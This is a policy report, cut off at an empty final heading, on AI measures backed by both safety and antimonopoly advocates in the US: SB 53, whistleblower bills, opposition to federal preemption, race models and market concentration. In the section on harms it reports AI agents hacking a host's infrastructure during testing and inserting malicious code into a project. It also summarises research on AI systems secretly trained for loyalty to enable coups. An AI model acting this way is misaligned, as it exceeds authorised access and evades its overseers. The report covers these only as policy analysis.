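# AI policies backed by both AI safety advocates and antimonopoly advocates in the United States

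## The two camps and what counts as a shared policy

AI safety advocates are people and groups who mainly want to prevent severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a system that escapes its developer's control. Antimonopoly advocates mainly want to limit concentrated private economic power through antitrust law and broader rules on market structure. Each camp has reason to distrust the other's remedies, since a licence requirement that keeps dangerous models off the market may also keep out competitors, and a market with many competitors may be harder to police. Yet both camps have backed whistleblower protection and safety disclosure, and both have fought attempts in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. In this report, a shared policy is a specific state or federal legal measure that organisations from both camps have sponsored, co-signed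 or separately endorsed.

Many of these measures concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. California's 2025 safety law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), identifies them by the computing power used in training. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a foundation model is one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks. It is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties. An earlier draft set the threshold at $100 million of computing power for training, according to the California Senate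 Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Under both versions, the duties depend on scale, so the state does not first have to show that a model is dangerous or that its developer dominates a market.

### The AI safety organisations

Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a small advocacy team that works in Washington and in state capitals. Encode says AI can improve everyday life but can also enable bioweapons, hurt children or escape human control. It refuses money from corporations and from executives at top AI companies. The Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both established funders of work on AI risk, support it. *Our values and priorities* lists preventing "extreme power concentration", a goal that an antimonopoly group could also list. Encode's staff say they actively look for "strange bedfellows".

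Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is harder to assign to one camp. Brad Carson, a former congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded it in late 2023. ARI works on current harms and national security as well as emerging risks, and its ten principles include counteracting concentration and avoiding regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it should restrain. Journalists nonetheless call it a safety group, which seems fair, if a little narrow. Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* (2026) used that label when ARI set up a state-level arm in September 2026 to work on frontier risks and on threats to workers and families.

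The other two groups have narrower agendas. The Secure AI Project is a nonprofit that promotes policies it considers pragmatic for reducing severe risks from frontier models. It concentrates on state bills that would make the largest developers show how they guard against those risks, according to *Secure AI Project*, a listing by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy affiliate of a research nonprofit, frames its work around American leadership in AI and threats to national security. Its priorities include domestic chip manufacturing and preventing malicious use, but not market power.

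### The antimonopoly organisations

American antitrust law, which dates from the Sherman Act of 1890, bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers. It also bars a firm from winning or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals, though being large is not illegal in itself. The Clayton Act of 1914 added a ban on mergers that may substantially lessen competition.

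Antimonopoly advocates want tougher enforcement of these statutes, but their programme is wider than antitrust. Economic Security Project's *Shaping Markets*, for instance, argues for public options, which are goods or services that government provides or arranges alongside private ones. This matters for AI because a publicly owned computing cluster is a public option.

The Open Markets Institute is the oldest of the specialist groups. Its team spent eight years as a programme within New America, a Washington think tank, before becoming independent in September 2017, and it fights monopoly through research, journalism and court briefs. The American Economic Liberties Project followed in February 2020. Its founders wanted to turn the movement's intellectual victories into policy, according to the group's *Our Story*. Its staff includes several veterans of the Federal Trade Commission, one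 of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. The camps also overlap. Nidhi Hegde, the project's executive director, previously worked at the Open Markets Institute and at the Omidyar Network, one of ARI's funders.

Two more organisations loosely belong here. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against the large technology companies on several issues, and its *About Us* lists antitrust alongside online safety, privacy and AI. Its stated purpose is to hold those companies accountable and make the internet more competitive, which is close enough to antimonopoly advocacy to include it. The Economic Security Project began in 2016 as a campaign for direct cash payments to Americans. It still supports guaranteed income, and now also works to build an antimonopoly movement. Its California counterpart, Economic Security California Action, has done the work most directly relevant to AI.

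### The groups in between

Four organisations appear in many of the same coalitions but fit neither definition cleanly. Demand Progress is the closest to the antimonopoly camp. David Segal, a Rhode Island lawmaker, and the technologist Aaron Swartz founded it in late 2010, and its first campaign opposed an internet copyright bill. Its *Corporate Power* describes a programme with "a focus on breaking up monopolies", and the group co-founded Freedom From Facebook and Google, a coalition that includes the Open Markets Institute. But Demand Progress also runs programmes on foreign policy and civil liberties, and its mission is to contest government power as well as corporate power.

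The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social consequences of AI and the industry behind it, also leans toward the antimonopoly side. It objects equally to the consolidation of power in very few companies, commercial surveillance, and a lack of public accountability. Its report *Artificial Power* goes further and treats AI as fundamentally a matter of power concentrated in Big Tech.

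Public Citizen, a consumer organisation founded in 1971 with a million members and supporters, resists corporate power in general. By its own account, it took up Big Tech and monopoly only in the 2020s, after decades of work on unsafe cars, dangerous drugs and toxic chemicals. Public Knowledge is furthest from both camps, since its *Mission Statement* commits it to free expression, an open internet and affordable communications. Either group may support an antitrust bill or an AI safety bill, but its support is evidence of a broad coalition rather than of agreement between the two camps.

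### How American AI law is made

States have acted first. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, but its narrower successor, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier safety laws.

A federal bill must pass the House and the Senate with the same text and then get the president's signature. It normally has to get through a committee first, and the committee's chair can decline to move it forward. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, chairs the Judiciary Committee, but his AI Whistleblower Protection Act falls to a different committee, so its supporters addressed their letter to that committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy. Because so many bills stall, legislators often try to attach a proposal to a bill Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defence bill.

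Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state laws, and Congress may also bar states from regulating a whole subject. The argument for preempting state AI laws is that the rules should be uniform nationwide. In January 2026 a coalition letter, Independent Women's *To the Members of Congress* (2026), asked Congress to temporarily preempt certain state AI laws. The signers argued that hundreds of state bills were fragmenting the rules, which harmed national security and competitiveness.

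How much power federal preemption takes from states depends on its wording. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states be stricter, while a ceiling stops them from going further. The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for a set number of years. States can also preempt local laws, as California's SB 53 does with local rules on frontier models.

One Senate rule has given opponents of preemption much of their leverage. The Senate passes bills by simple majority, but ending debate on most bills takes 60 of its 100 votes, so 41 senators can block them. Republicans held 53 seats in 2025, so a preemption clause in the defence bill needed Democratic votes. Senators made this point in a letter from the Office of Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, telling colleagues that Democrats had "direct control" over whether the moratorium became law.

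Certain budget bills can avoid the 60-vote rule through a procedure called reconciliation. Supporters of the moratorium tried that route first, in the summer of 2025, and lost 99–1, as Chris MacKenzie of ARI recalled in *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*. The filibuster, the tactic of endless debate, played no part in that defeat.

### Three grades of agreement

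The strongest form of agreement is joint sponsorship. In California, an outside organisation can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means that it helps draft the text and organises support. The legislator who carries the bill is its author. (Elsewhere, and in LegiScan's records, "sponsor" refers to the legislators.) Two safety groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53 with an antimonopoly group, Economic Security California Action. They jointly argued that company contracts may stop AI researchers from reporting dangers they are the first to see, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

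The sponsors had different reasons for supporting the bill, which combined safety provisions with a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. In Economic Security California Action's *California Assembly Passes SB 53, A World-Leading Advancement of AI Safety* (2025), the group's director, Teri Olle, devoted much of her statement to CalCompute and to the researchers and entrepreneurs whom Big Tech would otherwise lock out. Encode's fundamental goal was transparency about the risks of the most capable systems. Joint sponsorship can therefore rest on a bargain in which each side gets the part it wants, though both must publicly endorse the whole bill.

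Signing the same letter is a weaker form of shared support. In 2025 Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, joined Encode, ARI and many others in asking legislators to strike the moratorium from the budget bill. The American Economic Liberties Project also signed, as did school superintendents and groups fighting human trafficking.

Separate endorsement, the loosest of the three, means that organisations back the same measure independently and for their own reasons. SB 53 is also an example of this. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* listed Tech Oversight California among the bill's supporters, alongside several groups worried that AI could go rogue. The organisations' missions suggest different motives, though the list does not prove them. Support for a general idea does not qualify. For example, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund favours whistleblower protection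 as a way to expose AI-related security threats, but this counts towards a shared policy only once the organisation backs a particular bill.

A bill with three sponsors is better evidence of an alliance than a letter with hundreds of signatures. Signing a letter takes little effort, while sponsors commit staff time and political influence and have to accept each amendment. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers amended SB 53 to drop a requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raise the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Any of those changes could have driven a sponsor away, but all three sponsors still backed the bill in September.

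Letters with many signers also tend to be broad. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) announced a letter against putting a ban on state AI laws into the defence bill, with signers as varied as Mozilla, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Friends of the Earth and the Tech Oversight Project. The letter warned of harms ranging from decisions on rents to the production of biological weapons, so an organisation could sign even if it cared about only one of them. Because the request was only to keep the ban out, people who would write quite different AI laws could agree on it.

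Which groups sign a letter matters more than how many do. The Office of Senator Grassley publicised a letter from 22 groups supporting the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It is better evidence of a shared policy than the letter from 250, because its signers endorsed a specific bill. They included ARI, Encode, the Secure AI Project, Demand Progress and Public Knowledge, but the Tech Oversight Project was the only one of the four antimonopoly organisations described above to sign. MacKenzie reported in *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI* that ARI and Encode worked with Public Citizen, Demand Progress and others in Massachusetts in 2026 to collect thousands of signatures against a federal preemption proposal. The petition drive took more effort than signing a letter, but it is weaker evidence because the partners he named included none of the four.

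## Why AI safety advocates support these policies

AI safety advocates argue that developers know far more about their models' dangers than outsiders do. Most of the harm from those dangers would fall on people with no stake in the company, and a firm that slows down to prevent it may lose ground to its rivals. The advocates conclude that companies will do too little if left alone, and that government needs first information and then the power to act. Most of this argument supports the policies they share with antimonopoly advocates, but parts of it also support policies that antimonopoly advocates would resist.

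### What developers know, and who bears the harm

Companies train and test a model well before outsiders see it. The safety researcher Buck recalls in *How useful is the information you get* that OpenAI finished the main stage of GPT-4's training about seven months before release. Some models never come out. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Three months later, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies were worried about their companies' unreleased models. Outsiders have few ways to check whether those fears are justified.

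AI companies also control much of the evidence about risk. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* draws a parallel with tobacco, drug and chemical firms, and argues that AI developers may have reasons to conceal or distort what they learn about risk, or to avoid learning it. Voluntary promises have not solved this problem. Google told the Biden White House that it would publish reports on significant new models, but as Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* points out, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the model's safety results.

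The gap may be smaller than this suggests. Buck guessed in May 2026 that an insider's knowledge was worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. But Buck talks to company researchers all the time, and a state regulator presumably knows much less. Buck also expects the gap to widen if one company's AI begins to speed up its own research, because a firm with a secure lead has less reason to release its best models.

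AI models have already harmed people outside the companies that develop them. During testing in 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute also documented 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models, including an attempt to put malicious code into an open-source project. These incidents were not catastrophes, but the people affected had not agreed to take part. Economists call this kind of cost an externality. A firm deciding whether to spend another month on testing will consider its own possible losses and ignore most of everyone else's, which is the basic argument for making developers liable for harm.

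### The race between developers

Rivalry between labs makes the problem worse. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a former OpenAI researcher's warning that even if one lab wants to be responsible, "others can still cut corners to catch up". The warning describes a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each party expects to gain by defecting.

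The example below illustrates this with invented numbers and borrows from two formal models. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careful developers pay a cost for safety and careless ones move faster. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers split a market in proportion to their speed. Suppose that developers A and B compete for a market worth 12. Caution costs a developer 1, and a developer that chooses speed moves twice as fast as a cautious one. Each developer that chooses speed also creates a risk of disaster, with an expected loss of 2 to A, 2 to B and 10 to everyone else.

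| A chooses | B chooses | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Expected loss to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | Caution | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Caution | Speed | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Speed | Caution | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| Speed | Speed | 2 | 2 | 20 |

If A and B are both cautious, each gets half the market, worth 6, and pays 1 for safety. If A alone speeds up, it takes two-thirds of the market, worth 8, and loses 2 to the risk it creates. A therefore earns more by speeding up whether B is cautious (6 instead of 5) or fast (2 instead of 1). B faces the same choice, so both speed up and earn 2 each, although each would earn 5 if both were cautious. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same outcome, in which all the companies invest less in safety than they would like and their relative positions hardly change.

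The result depends on who bears the risk. By choosing speed, A gains 2 in market share and saves 1 on safety, but adds 2 to its own expected losses. If those added losses were above 3, A would choose caution without any law. A liability rule that cost a fast developer more than 1 extra would have the same effect. *To regulate or not* places the risk on the careless developer alone, which gives it some reason to hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes a catastrophe that hits winners and losers alike. The risk of disaster is ordinarily a reason to wait, but it doesn't affect a firm's decision if the firm will suffer from its rival's disaster whether it waits or not.

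The 2020 model also includes a chance that customers learn of a developer's carelessness and abandon its product. With the numbers above, and the risk of disaster unchanged, caution is the better choice against a cautious rival if that chance is more than one in eight. (The same is true against a fast rival, if customers who leave one developer go to the other.) Disclosure rules and whistleblower protections raise that chance. They could therefore change developers' behaviour even if the government never banned an AI model, but only if customers care about safety.

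The experimental evidence is mixed. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The planned tests did not find the expected effects. Unsafe choices were no less common at 90% than at 60%, and participants' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

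A later exploratory analysis of 338 participants found that people were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so or when they were falling behind. This supports safety advocates' view of rivalry, though less strongly than a successful planned test would have. The analysis also suggests that the table is too pessimistic, because a rival's caution made players more likely to switch to caution. The risk in the experiment fell only on the player who took it, so the results don't show how people act when strangers would bear the harm.

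The companies' own conduct is mixed evidence for the claim that no firm can slow down alone. In late February 2026 the Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) treats this as one company stepping in where another had refused on safety grounds. Yet in August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's delay weakens the claim because no law required it, but a company can reverse a voluntary delay at any time.

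### Information first, then power

Information comes first because regulators can hardly set sensible limits, or notice when someone breaks them, without knowing what a company has built and what its tests found. Employees are an obvious source, and Marks, a researcher quoted by Fortune (2026), said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Whistleblower protection lets them speak without losing their jobs, while disclosure laws require the company itself to report. Buck notes that SB 53 requires developers to report to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months on risks from models they use internally. A federal ban on enforcing state AI laws would end those reports unless Congress replaced them, so safety groups have a direct reason to oppose preemption.

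In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for binding regulation and argued that transparency was no longer enough, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he has also called for mandatory government vetting of the most advanced systems before release. His call for vetting should carry less weight than the same call from an independent group, because vetting might keep out smaller competitors, even though it would also bind Anthropic.

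### Concentrated power as a catastrophe

Some AI safety advocates see concentrated power as a danger in itself. The fullest statement of this concern is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Even dictators need other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire and civil servants can refuse to carry out orders, which has always limited what a small group can do. The paper argues that AI systems could remove this limit by replacing those people.

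The paper describes three ways this might happen. Institutions could openly build AI systems that obey one leader. A company executive could secretly train systems to be loyal to him or her, and have each generation pass that loyalty to the next until military systems had it too. Or a handful of people could keep the strongest capabilities in hacking, weapons design and strategy to themselves. All three depend on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when the paper came out.

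Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect the number of leading AI projects to shrink, because training costs are rising and frontier AI has many features of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. A leader could then extend its advantage by buying more chips or lobbying for restrictions on competitors. An antimonopoly advocate could agree with this, though the harm here is the loss of democratic government rather than high prices or blocked competitors.

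Several of the paper's remedies match the shared policies. It recommends that companies disclose their safeguards, their risk assessments and the capabilities of their models, including models they use only internally. It also recommends protecting whistleblowers in case other kinds of transparency fail. It favours "vertical disintegration", which means encouraging specialist firms to adapt and sell access to models and discouraging AI companies from designing their own chips. It also argues that militaries should buy from several independent suppliers.

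The paper's other remedies are further from the antimonopoly programme. It suggests that regulation could require approval before certain dangerous developments or deployments. It also suggests sharing some hazardous capabilities only with trusted parties such as auditors and legislators. The risk it describes comes from heads of state as much as from chief executives, so moving power from companies to the government would not remove that risk.

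It is unclear how many AI safety advocates share this fear. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar counted only a few dozen people working on AI-driven power concentration. She argues that it could be very hard to reverse, because strikes and uprisings lose their force once machines do the work and the fighting. But she presents the solutions as tentative, and warns that stronger government oversight of AI companies could make it easier for officials to seize power.

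### Where the same reasoning leads elsewhere

Fear of a race can be an argument for fewer developers. A single developer would have no competitor to outrun, as Hadshar acknowledges, and fewer people would have access to capabilities that could help someone make a biological weapon. Hadshar replies that regulation and technical work can reduce those dangers without a monopoly, and that competing to become the only developer might itself encourage reckless risks. Forethought also accepts that one central project could ease the race and improve security, but advises against it unless other risks make it necessary. A safety advocate who fears an escaped AI more than a coup could reasonably favor a single developer.

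Disclosure could also backfire. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which firms trade safety for a better chance of winning. In their original paper, *Racing to the Precipice*, they found that danger rose as teams learned more about one another's capabilities. Disclosure laws may therefore help if they reveal a company's safety practices, but may not if they show competitors exactly how far behind they are. Confidential reports to a regulator avoid some of this problem.

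If competition keeps any one developer from slowing down alone, the most direct solution is for developers to slow down together, which antitrust law may forbid. If release itself is dangerous, the solution may be licensing. A race between countries calls for measures beyond American law, and state disclosure laws cannot fix it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race between the United States and China would leave less time for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and could let the least cautious party decide the outcome.

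### The objection about present harms

Critics argue that talk of future catastrophe distracts from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, surveillance and pressure on wages. It may also help AI companies by making their products sound more powerful than they are. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's *The AI Con* (2025) among the works on this dispute. The objection has some merit in a legislature, where time is short and a governor who has just signed one AI bill may feel less pressure to sign another.

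Felstead also cites a 2021 paper by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas that offers a reply. They propose an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same practical measure without settling why it matters most. Whistleblower protection suits this well because it could protect an engineer who reports either a biased hiring tool or a model that helped a tester design a pathogen. The reply is weaker for laws limited to frontier models, such as SB 53, which does not apply to a landlord who sets rents with a much smaller system.

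## Why antimonopoly advocates support these policies

Antimonopoly advocates focus on the structure of the AI industry rather than the behaviour of AI models. In their view, a few companies control what everyone else needs to build or run AI, which lets them overcharge customers, shut out rivals and pressure the officials who are supposed to supervise them. These advocates can support a safety disclosure law without expecting a catastrophe, because the law reduces a powerful company's control over what the public knows.

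### Who controls each layer

Law professors Narechania and Sitaraman make the fullest version of the case in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. In their example, the ChatGPT application uses OpenAI's GPT-4 model, which runs in Microsoft's cloud on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC made.

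The AI supply chain is most concentrated in chips and the equipment used to make them. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the equipment for making the smallest chips, and it charges up to $200 million per machine. TSMC had a record 72.5% of the market for contract manufacturing of all kinds of chips in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Narechania and Sitaraman found that only TSMC and Samsung make the small, powerful chips that AI needs.

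Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processing units, the main type of AI chip, in late 2024, according to the Open Markets Institute's *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025). Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects that Nvidia will account for about 91% of the year's citations of AI chips, though citations are a weaker indicator than sales. Google is the main exception. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, it holds about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, and three quarters of that comes from chips it designed itself.

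Amazon had 26% of the world cloud computing market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas 2026). Their combined share of 61% was one percentage point lower than a year earlier, and Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time. Ownership of AI chips, by contrast, has become more concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

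The market for models looks more open. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, while SpaceX's AI lab and Meta used fewer. But OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. Anthropic rents most of its computing power from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Google also owns DeepMind, which competes with Anthropic. Labs have some choice of supplier, since SpaceX now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

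Sitaraman acknowledges in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that applications are the most competitive layer. The paper opens with DeepSeek, a small Chinese firm whose models matched or beat those of the American giants in early 2025 with a fraction of their resources. Sitaraman takes this as evidence that competition drives innovation. It is also evidence that newcomers can break into the model layer, though DeepSeek did not loosen control of chips or cloud computing.

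### What the camp fears

Narechania and Sitaraman worry most about companies that sell a necessity to their competitors. A cloud provider with its own AI models could charge other developers more, serve them last or copy their products. In 2019, for example, Amazon released a database service based on MongoDB, an open-source product, and profited from other people's work. Investors may therefore refuse to finance any start-up that a dominant company could drive out of business.

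Some of the harms are political. The Open Markets Institute points out that Amazon's cloud business stopped serving WikiLeaks after a senator pressured it, and suspended Parler, a right-wing social network, after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Whatever one thinks of either decision, a single company could decide whether an organisation stayed online, and in the WikiLeaks case a politician needed to persuade only that company. Forethought has a similar concern about concentrated power when it warns of AI-enabled coups.

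Concentration also leaves the economy with single points of failure. A war or an earthquake in Taiwan could cut off the supply of advanced chips. If a major provider failed, the hospitals and banks that rely on it would go down together. Safety advocates who worry about cyberattacks by AI systems have reason to care about this too.

### Why antitrust suits are not enough

Narechania and Sitaraman want antitrust suits to continue, but a suit comes after the damage is done, can take years, and usually binds only the company that loses. The Supreme Court has also made several kinds of antitrust cases hard to win.

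A cloud provider could charge independent developers so much for computing power that they cannot compete with its own AI lab. In 2009 the Supreme Court rejected a complaint about similar pricing by AT&T, which sold internet lines to rival providers at high wholesale prices while keeping its own retail price low. The Court reasoned that because AT&T had no duty to sell to those rivals, it had no duty to offer them fair terms. If the cloud provider instead sold below cost to drive out a smaller cloud company, the smaller company would have to show that the provider was likely to recoup its losses later.

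The two professors therefore prefer rules that apply before anyone does wrong. They reject the objection that AI is changing too fast for such rules, because even though models change every few months, they still depend on clouds, which still depend on chips. They also argue that if a government waits until it understands the industry perfectly, the industry may by then be too powerful to regulate.

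### The antimonopoly toolkit

Most of the rules antimonopoly advocates propose come from the law of railways, telephones and electricity. **Structural separation** bans a company from combining certain lines of business. The Hepburn Act of 1906 stopped railways from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, to keep them from favouring their own freight. Narechania and Sitaraman would separate cloud computing from the layers above it, so Google, Amazon and Microsoft would each have to choose between their cloud business and their AI models. The rule is easy to enforce because regulators only have to check whether a company is in the forbidden business. It would also make Google DeepMind another lab that had to support itself financially, which might intensify the race that safety advocates fear.

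**Non-discrimination rules** let a company keep both businesses but require it to treat outside customers as it treats its own divisions. Amazon's cloud business would have to publish its prices and serve all customers on equal terms. TSMC and Nvidia would have to treat customers equally during chip shortages, and OpenAI could face the same duty towards companies that build applications on its models. Regulators might also set prices directly. These rules are harder to enforce than separation, and for AI models they would need careful exceptions, because a developer must be able to refuse a customer it suspects of designing a weapon.

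**Interoperability rules** make it easier for customers to change suppliers, just as laws that let telephone customers keep their numbers make it easier to change carriers. The rules might require cloud providers to make their systems compatible and model developers to accept requests in a common format. A company could then replace an OpenAI model with a Google one without rewriting its software. Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest requiring competitors to take part in federated learning, in which participants train a shared model while each keeps its own data.

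A **public option** for cloud computing would give researchers and small companies an alternative to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and put some pressure on their prices. California's CalCompute follows this idea. But a government that merely buys computing time for researchers from those three companies strengthens them. The pilot of the federal version, the National AI Research Resource, began as a counterweight to concentrated power, but the Biden administration later recast it as a project for national competitiveness, as the AI Now Institute complained in 2025.

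**Cooperatives** give ownership to users. Universities, charities and government could jointly own a cloud for research, or people who contributed data to a model could earn a stake in it. This is the least developed of the proposals. Congress has already funded **industrial policy**, committing $52.7 billion to semiconductors in 2022. Narechania and Sitaraman want officials to weigh competition when they choose which companies to subsidise, so that the money does not just strengthen incumbents the size of Intel.

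The Open Markets Institute proposed a similar programme to the Trump administration in March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. It wanted the government to regulate cloud computing as a public utility, build public computing capacity and stop using procurement to enrich Big Tech. It relied more on enforcement than the professors did. Antitrust agencies would scrutinise partnerships between AI developers and large technology companies as if they were mergers, and a company that had abused a monopoly might have to sell its cloud business. A company that misused people's data might have to delete the data and the algorithms trained on it, a harsher penalty than a fine.

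### Disclosure, whistleblowers and many enforcers

Disclosure has long been part of the antimonopoly agenda. Utilities once had to file their prices publicly, because nobody could prove discrimination without knowing what other customers paid. Publishing a frontier AI developer's safety plan serves a similar purpose by letting outsiders compare what the company promised with what it did.

Protecting employees who report misconduct gives regulators a source of information that does not depend on a company's customers or competitors, who may stay silent. Narechania and Sitaraman note that businesses might be afraid to report a platform they depend on, and that AI companies may avoid suing one another because each buys something from the others. Employees face a greater risk in reporting misconduct because the company pays their salary.

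Antimonopoly advocates also expect large companies to get federal agencies to act in their interests. The AI Now Institute argued in 2025 that the Trump administration had weakened the agencies that restrain corporate power, including by firing Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission. The government was still pursuing antitrust cases against Google and Meta, but AI Now doubted that these would address the sources of power in AI, and reported that technology companies were seeking political favours to end the cases.

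Companies have a harder time capturing fifty states than one agency. If the Federal Trade Commission drops an investigation, a state attorney general can start another. Forty state attorneys general opposed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. The American Economic Liberties Project objected that it would block dozens of bipartisan laws meant to hold Big Tech accountable, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*. The project had also counted nearly 50 state policies on AI and children's online safety that the industry was trying to override through trade agreements. Companies that fail to stop state laws may therefore turn to Congress, and then to trade negotiations.

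Much of the antimonopoly programme needs strong federal regulators, because states cannot easily break up Google or set prices for a worldwide cloud business. But companies would have good reason to try to capture an agency with the power to set Amazon's prices. Structural separation is less vulnerable to capture because it leaves officials less discretion. State enforcement is more useful as a backup to federal action than as a substitute for it.

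Competition protects the public more directly, by letting customers switch suppliers. The Open Markets Institute argues that a concentrated market offers people fewer AI products, including fewer safe ones. Disclosure helps a hospital learn about a model's safety record, and competition helps it find another supplier if that record is worrying, so the two camps' remedies can reinforce each other. But the hospital will mostly protect itself and its patients. It has little reason to pay more for a model because a cheaper one might help a stranger build a weapon, so competition can't replace laws against that kind of harm.

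### The suspicion that safety serves the laboratories

Many antimonopoly advocates nonetheless distrust the safety movement. According to the AI Now Institute, AI companies said in 2023 that they were worried about safety and wanted regulation, and governments then focused on existential risk, often instead of enforcing existing laws against harms that were already happening. Most of the resulting safety work was voluntary. The American and British AI safety institutes developed standards with companies such as Scale AI and Anthropic, and AI Now concluded that the industry had persuaded the government to follow its lead.

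The companies became less enthusiastic about regulation when California proposed binding rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told Congress that regulation was "essential", but within fifteen months he was lobbying against what AI Now calls a minor safety provision. Much of the industry opposed SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Anthropic opposed the bill at first, then wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Antimonopoly advocates also criticize Anthropic, despite its reputation for caution. Open Markets Institute's *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* lists it and OpenAI with Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon as the powerful corporations leading the change.

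This history supports only part of the suspicion that binding safety rules serve the largest laboratories. If they did, those laboratories had little reason to fight SB 1047. AI Now describes the bill as a narrow intervention and criticises the companies for resisting it. AI Now's complaint is a good reason to prefer laws to voluntary agreements, and Encode and the Secure AI Project were asking for a law when they sponsored SB 53. The suspicion is more justified for licensing, which could entrench the companies able to afford it.

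Money is a separate source of distrust. AI Now argues that philanthropic interest in existential risk ended up tightening the government's ties to the industry. Encode responds by refusing industry money. This addresses the charge that companies pay it directly, but it can't rule out subtler influence, because donors may have made their fortunes in technology and safety researchers often share training and assumptions with people inside the labs.

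ARI's record is more mixed, despite its stated opposition to regulatory capture. In November 2024 it joined a letter urging Congress to speed up permits for energy projects. AI Now attributes that letter to a coalition of fossil fuel companies and technology lobbyists. Joining it does not show that the industry controls ARI, which has its own interest in American competitiveness, but it helps explain why an antimonopoly group might hesitate to treat ARI as an ally on every issue.

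### Investors who also talk about competition

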